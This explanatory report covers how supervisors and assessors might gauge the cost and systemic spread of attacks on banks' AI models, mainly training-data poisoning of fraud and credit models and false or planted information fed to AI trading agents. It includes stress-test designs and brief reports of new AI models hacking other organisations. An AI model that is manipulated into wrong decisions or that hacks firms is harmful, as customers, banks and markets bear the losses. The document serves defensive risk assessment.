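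The row with the largest direct loss may not be the most expensive for the lender. If the 150 refused applicants proved discrimination in separate US lawsuits, each could receive up to $10,000 in punitive damages, or $1.5 million in total, on top of compensation. In a class action, punitive damages would be capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Either way, the refusals could cost far more than the $40,500 in lost profit. But the applicants would first have to show a breach, and the employee's deception makes intent hard to prove.

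The same access logs can help the lender if they show that only three trusted employees could alter loan outcomes and that the lender reviewed their changes every month. They can hurt the lender if they show that 400 people had access and that an auditor complained about it two years earlier, even though the poisoned data, the wrong decisions and the $316,500 are the same in both cases.

### Why the size of the loss doesn't predict the fine

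Two trading errors that involved neither machine learning nor an attacker are useful comparisons with Two Sigma. In late July 2012 the US broker Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of them. When the software went live on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it sent more than four million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before trading opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

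On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up of 711 warnings that showed only the first 18 lines. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and UK regulators fined it £61.6 million (about $78 million), reduced from £88 million by a 30% discount for settling early. Germany's regulator fined it almost €13 million more.

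| Case | Loss | Who lost the money | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million | The firm | $12 million | Under 3% |
| Two Sigma | About $165 million | Some clients, until the firm repaid them | $90 million | 55% |
| Citigroup, UK fines only | About $48 million | The firm | About $78 million | About 160% |

The smallest loss led to a fine more than six times as large as the fine that followed the largest loss. Three cases from different regulators and years can't establish a general pattern, but they are enough to rule out estimating a fine as a fixed percentage of the loss.

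Regulators' penalty formulas help explain the differences. UK regulators often start from a firm's revenue in the business concerned and adjust for the seriousness of the breach. US banking law sets some penalties per day. A bank that recklessly engages in an unsafe practice and causes more than a minimal loss can owe up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation. Over 200 days the maximum is $5 million, whether the bank lost $1 million or $100 million. The maximum is higher if the bank acted knowingly and caused a substantial loss. Late discovery can therefore increase the penalty as well as the loss, and ignoring a warning can move the bank into a higher penalty tier.

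Regulators also choose which cases to pursue. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over what it had told investors about its security, after attackers had planted malicious code in one of its products. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), the court dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC later dropped the rest, citing its discretion. Different commissioners might have continued the case or never brought it. SolarWinds paid no penalty in the case but had two years of legal costs.

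An assessor can still show how much a possible penalty would add to the expected cost. For the lender with the poisoned model, a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty would add $500,000, more than the direct loss of $316,500, while a 1% chance would add $100,000. The assessor can't determine from published data which probability is right, and so should report the possible penalty next to the direct loss rather than combine them into one total.

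## Assessing effects on the wider financial system

A bank can refund its customers, pay a fine and replace its model without harming any other bank. The harm becomes systemic only if it spreads until the financial system no longer provides its services to the economy, so that, for example, sound businesses can't borrow or wages don't arrive. None of the attacks and failures described so far came close to that. To judge whether another one could cause systemic harm, an assessor has to work out how the harm would reach other firms and what else would have to go wrong.

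### Five routes from one model to many firms

| Route | Example | What it needs to become systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, supplier or data | Ten banks use the same fraud model, and a faulty update reaches them all | Banks with a large share of the market, a fault that changes decisions at most of them, and no quick replacement |
| Similar models that react alike | Separately built trading models all sell on the same false report | A lot of money behind the models, similar holdings, and too few buyers who disagree |
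| Forced sales | Funds that invest borrowed money have to sell after prices fall | Heavy borrowing against the same assets, in a market with few buyers |
| Interrupted payments | A bank stops sending payments, and the banks it owes run short of cash | A bank at the centre of the payment system, a long interruption, and too little spare cash or central bank lending |
| Loss of confidence | Depositors hear that one bank's records are wrong and withdraw money from others | Doubt about which banks are affected, and money that people can withdraw quickly |

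The routes can combine, as in a scenario from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025, where many lenders use the same open-source component or data library. An unnoticed error leads them all to misjudge the same risks and misprice their loans. Several large banks then suffer losses together, and they either lend less or lose the confidence of their depositors and investors. This could take years, because loans take time to default. The Bank compares the scenario to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders also mispriced risk collectively.

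Forced sales take effect much faster. Suppose a fund has invested $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money in one share, and its lenders cap its holdings at five times its own money. If a false report lowers the share price by 5%, the fund loses $25 million and must sell $100 million of shares to meet the cap. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 2%, this one fund deepens the fall from 5% to 5.2%. Ten such funds would deepen it to about 7.7%, because each fund's sales cause losses for the other nine.

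*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates how selling can spread among ordinary savers rather than funds with borrowed money. The savers use AI financial advisers, which run on a few language models and check each client's risk against current prices. When clients sell, prices fall, and the advisers' next risk checks use those lower prices, which can lead more clients to sell.

The same fault can do more damage when markets are stressed or confidence is weak. The OECD lists both among the conditions that can make a cyberattack systemic, along with shared suppliers and concentrated services. An assessor should therefore test the effects of a fault in both stressed and calm markets.

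### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each face a 5% chance that their fraud model fails in a given year. If the models are independent, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{10-k}\approx 0.00006,$$

or about 6 in 100,000. If all ten banks use one model, they all fail together in 5 years out of 100, which makes a mass failure almost 800 times as likely. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

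| | Ten independent models | One shared model | Own models, one shared data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one bank's model fails | 40% | 5% | 34% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.006% | 5% | 1% |

In the last column, the shared data have a 1% chance of failing and causing all ten models to fail, and each bank's own faults make up the rest of its 5%. Although the shared data account for only a fifth of each bank's risk, a mass failure is about 160 times as likely as with independent models. The probability of a mass failure is almost exactly the probability that the shared part fails, so an assessor most needs to find out how likely that part is to fail.

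Sharing a model can still be better, because a specialist supplier may build a better one than a small bank could. If the shared model fails in only 1% of years, the expected number of failures drops from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. The banks would have fewer failures overall but a higher risk of failing together.

The calculation also assumes that when the model fails, every bank that uses it fails. Banks with the same model may set different thresholds and run other checks, so an attack that works at one bank may not work at another. The formula in *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI adoption by US banks, assumes that the correlation between two banks' decisions rises with the overlap between their suppliers, so it can't be evidence for that effect.

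Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the argument to AI agents. They show mathematically that when agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents can't lower. For real banks, this floor depends on how often the shared model fails and how much money each failure affects, and both still need to be measured.

### Simulating interrupted payments

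Central banks record large transfers between banks, so economists can simulate a real day with some of the payments removed. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) did this in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They assumed that a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day, but not from receiving them. In the simulation, money accumulated at that bank and other banks ended the day short of funds.

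Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee count a bank as impaired if its reserves, the money it holds at the Federal Reserve, end the day more than two standard deviations below their recent average. On average, the attack impaired 6% of the other banks. These were mostly large and held 31% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank, according to the final version of the paper (2022) in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The 2021 revision of the working paper gave 38%, which is still widely quoted.

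A bank whose reserves average $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, counts as impaired in this sense when its reserves fall below $8 billion. It has not failed at that point and can still pay most of what it owes. The Federal Reserve could also lend to banks that ran short.

The researchers then let banks react by stopping payments once their shortfall during the day exceeds their largest of the year. This hardly changes the share of impaired banks, but the payments banks withhold can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. That would be only roughly 7% of an ordinary day's payments, because Fedwire carries about $2.8 trillion a day, over 30 times US output per working day.

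When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated an attack on a technology supplier with several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired. This figure appears to include the supplier's clients, which the scenario disables from the start, so it isn't comparable with the 38%.

*Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises*, an IMF working paper (Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam, 2025), replayed payments from February 2024 in TARGET, the euro area's system for large payments. The results cover only participants that connect through the Bank of Finland.

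| Scenario | Unsettled payments a day | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The largest bank can't send payments for four hours | 52 | €191 million |
| A shared supplier fails, and the five largest banks can't send payments for four hours | 296 | €2,677 million |
| The whole payment system is down for ten hours | Almost none | €0.2 million |

The shared supplier looks far more dangerous than the payment system itself, largely because of how the researchers built the scenarios. They deleted the affected payments in the first two scenarios, but in the third, where the payment system closes, they only delayed them, and the system cleared the queue when it reopened. Nearly all the unsettled money in the supplier scenario consists of the deleted payments. The other banks had enough cash to keep paying, so there were almost no knock-on effects.

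The two studies are compatible. The New York researchers measured how far reserves fell, while the IMF team, Khiaonarong and colleagues, measured whether payments still went through. Many of the US banks that counted as impaired might still have been able to make their payments. The IMF team warns that longer outages could be worse and that a loss of confidence could spread trouble, but their simulation doesn't include loss of confidence.

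Neither study is about a deceived model. Both simulations start with an interruption to payments, which a fraud model wouldn't cause by missing fraud, because it would let the payments through. It could cause an interruption only if it blocked genuine payments on a large scale, or if the bank stopped paying after discovering the fault.

### Simulated markets with AI traders

No central bank has records of a market full of AI traders, so researchers build artificial ones. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between traders, the variance of their average across $N$ traders is

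$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. From tests of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, the researchers estimate a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. About half of the variance remains however many such traders join the market.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while pairs from the same company were no more alike than others. Ross and colleagues conclude that better models can make markets riskier, but a higher correlation isn't enough to establish this. Suppose two models share an error with variance 1 and each has its own random error with variance 3, so their correlation is 0.25. If better models reduce the variance of the random errors to 1, the correlation rises to 0.5, but the variance of the shared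 error, and so the floor, is still 1. The test is also small, since its 21 pairs come from only seven models, none among the strongest now available.

In a market simulation, researchers replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then showed every trader the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the test is closer to planting instructions than to publishing ordinary false news. The researchers ran each setting only three times, with one kind of AI in the market at a time.

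Mixing different AI models may not prevent instability. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in a simulated market and found that bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the traders tended to create them. More advanced models adapted to the others, which could raise their own profits but also make prices more volatile.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimate how many agents it takes to cause a crash. They first gave three language models a position of 300 shares and a false headline about an official investigation. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always selling the whole position. They then put agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for a single $100 stock, in which other traders bought when the price fell below $100.

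Without AI agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on one of the models, DeepSeek, it lowered the price by at least 5% in 2% of runs. The same happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300. Speed matters as much as the amount sold. A separate program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%, but 400 agents holding the same number of shares decided within four minutes and crashed the market every time.

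These numbers apply to a thinly traded share, and it would take far more sellers to have the same effect on a large company's shares. The agents all used the same model and held the same share, and almost all of them received the headline. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. If 0.3% of those accounts held the same thinly traded share, there would be about as many of them as there were agents in the largest of these runs, but nobody outside the brokers knows how much such accounts have in common.

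The three models did not always react alike. When shown the false tweet that moved US shares in 2013, two almost always sold, while the third usually held its shares and asked for confirmation. In the simulation, the trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs, but an automatic freeze on the agents' orders and loss limits set outside the language model each prevented the crashes.

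A crash in one share isn't systemic. After the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered quickly, and banks and payment systems kept working. None of these simulations includes funds that fail, banks that stop lending, or any other way for falling prices to harm people who own no shares.

### Whether different models make the same errors

Choosing a different model supplier from its competitors may not reduce a bank's exposure enough, because research on language models suggests that errors may be correlated across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. Ross and colleagues report that when two of these models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings and concludes that counting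 suppliers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

The 60% should be compared with how often unrelated models would agree. On a question with four options, two models that each chose a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. They would agree more often if one wrong option was especially plausible, even if the models had nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on which models and questions the test includes.

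Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about the future and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, if two forecasters both give heads a 50% chance on every coin toss, their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake.

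All this research concerns language models, which learn from much the same public text. Banks train many of their credit and fraud models on their own customers' records, so those models' errors may be less alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* mentions an index that Sahoo and Sahoo developed in 2026 to measure correlated errors in credit, but such work is rare. Supervisors could measure shared errors directly by giving several banks' models the same test applications and counting the wrong approvals they have in common.

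The table sets each method against the steps from an attack on a model to its wider effects.

| Method | What it assumes | What it calculates | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenbach and colleagues | A bank can't send payments for a day | Other banks' reserves and withheld payments | How an attack on a model would stop payments, or whether any bank would fail |
| Khiaonarong and colleagues | Five banks can't send payments for four hours | Unsettled payments and cash shortfalls | How an attack on a model would stop payments, or how customers would react |
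| Ross and colleagues | Every AI trader sees the same false comments | Trades and prices | Firms' losses, forced sales or effects on lending |
| Wang and Saxena | A false headline reaches almost every agent, and all hold one share | Trades, prices and the effect of some defences | Effects on other shares, banks or the economy |
| Studies of correlated errors | Test questions stand in for real decisions | How often models are wrong together | Attacks, changed decisions or money |

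No study follows one attack from the model's inputs to its effects on the economy. Combining the results of separate studies wouldn't fill the gap, because the false headline in the market simulations doesn't cause the stopped payments in the payment simulations.

### Official reviews and the call for AI stress tests

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. The FSB was mainly concerned about dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. A second report in October 2025, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked comparable data.

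The Bank of England's analysis of April 2025 covers similar topics. It is one of the few official reviews to mention data poisoning, though only briefly and as a form of cyberattack. The Bank recognises that AI could make markets safer, for instance by helping funds to manage risk better and avoid forced sales. It gives no probabilities or estimates of loss, but suggests that future system-wide exercises could explore AI risks.

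In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would bring their services to financial firms under official oversight.

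Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected the criticism in April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risks could grow quickly. Breeden agreed that stress tests are useful but didn't promise the dedicated test the committee wanted. Instead, the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, adding AI to its cyber tests, and working with foreign authorities to simulate when AI traders might trade in the same direction at once.

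The assessment in April concerned generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't establish how older kinds of model could affect the wider financial system. In a 2024 survey by UK regulators, 64% of firms used or planned to use AI to detect fraud. If many banks used the same conventional fraud model, it could be a shared weakness even if none of them gave AI agents access to their payment systems.

Later official work has focused on hacking. The Bank doesn't appear to have published results from its herding simulations. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the committee in July that system-wide cyber tests would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms and failures among shared suppliers (Bailey, 2026). In October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that US regulators were questioning banks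 about AI agents, while British and euro-area supervisors were pressing them to improve their recovery plans.

The academic paper *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a test closer to what the committee asked for. Supervisors would give many firms' models the same extreme signal, measure how similar the models are, and include the second-round effects of the models' reactions. Firms with highly correlated models would have to hold more capital. The paper presents this as conditional on its theoretical model, so supervisors would first need evidence that the similarity measure predicts real losses.

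### Hacked banks and manipulated models

Reports from 2026 often use "AI risk" both for AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in financial firms' software and for attacks that mislead a bank's own credit or fraud model, which may not require hacking. Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, wrote to G20 finance officials about the first danger on 31 August. Hindustan Times reported that his letter followed incidents in which new models from AI companies had hacked other organisations. The letter said little about the second danger.

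| | AI used to hack a bank | Manipulation of a bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Software, access rights or stored data | The model's inputs or training records |
| Access needed | A way into the bank's or a supplier's systems | Sometimes only an ordinary customer account |
| Usual first sign | An intruder's traces, or systems that stop working | Complaints or unpaid loans, weeks or months later |
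| Main remedy | Close the gap and restore clean systems | Correct the records, retrain the model and review past decisions |

Preparations for an outage may not help against a poisoned model. Bailey's letter urges firms to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, which would help a bank whose computers no longer work. But if someone poisoned the training records six months ago, restoring last month's backup will bring back the poisoned model.

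The dangers overlap when a hacker breaks in to alter training records or the model itself. Testers should record this as one event with two parts, because the bank would have to remove the intruder and also find the decisions the altered model changed.

### A test in which the model stays online

Most of the payment scenarios above involve a system that stops, but this test covers a less visible failure. In it, ten large banks use the same supplier's fraud model. Each bank uses the model for 100 million payments a month, of which 0.2% are fraudulent, with an average value of $250. An attacker corrupts the supplier's training data, and after the next update the model gives low scores to fraudulent payments that follow a certain pattern. The model still responds on time, and the supplier's usual checks find nothing wrong.

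1. **Replay the payments.** Each bank runs the same past payments through the correct model and the corrupted one, using its own thresholds, rules and analysts. The differences are the changed decisions.
2. **Let the fraudsters respond.** One team plays the fraudsters and sends more payments of the kinds that succeed.
3. **Release information slowly.** The banks receive customers' complaints with realistic delays, and nobody tells them that the model is at fault.
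4. **Make the banks decide.** They can keep the model, tighten its threshold, or switch it off and use simpler rules. The organisers record who shares information with whom, and when.
5. **Follow the effects elsewhere.** The organisers add up refunds and the burden on receiving banks, count customers who can't pay, and track whether any bank runs short of cash.

The third step tests whether the banks can find the fault together when none could find it alone. Suppose each bank normally gets 25 complaints a week about payments that follow the pattern, and the fault at first adds eight. The weekly number varies by about five by chance, so one bank would probably see nothing unusual. Ten banks together would get 80 complaints more than their usual 250, which is about five times the normal variation in the combined total. If the banks pooled their figures every week, they could find the fault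 before most fraudsters heard about it.

The fraud losses alone would be unlikely to endanger the banks. If the share of frauds caught fell from 80% to 60% and attempts doubled, as in the earlier payment example, each bank would lose an extra $30 million a month. Over three months, the ten banks would lose an extra $900 million in total, or $90 million each. That is less than 0.5% of the capital of a bank with $20 billion.

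The banks' response could do more harm. If one bank switched off the model and its simpler rules blocked 3% of genuine payments, about 100,000 payments a day would fail, but many customers could pay from an account at another bank. If all ten banks did the same, about a million payments a day would fail, and customers would have few alternatives. Some might take the blocked payments as a sign that their bank was in trouble and withdraw their money. The organisers can only assume how many would, so they should repeat the test with several assumptions.

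Comparing four runs would separate the causes:

| Run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All ten banks use the correct model | Gives the normal level of fraud and blocked payments |
| One bank uses the corrupted model | Measures the harm without sharing |
| All ten banks use the corrupted model | Measures the added harm from sharing |
| The shared model is unavailable at all ten banks | Shows how wrong answers differ from an outage |

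In an outage, the banks know at once that they need a substitute. When a model gives wrong answers but seems to work, they have to decide on weak evidence whether to switch it off. A bank that waits loses more to fraud, while one that acts too early blocks honest customers unnecessarily.

The organisers should define a systemic result before they start, for example as more than 5% of households being unable to make essential payments for two days. Several days of blocked wage and rent payments could meet that definition, even if they cost the banks far less than $900 million of fraud losses spread across ten sound banks, which would not meet it.
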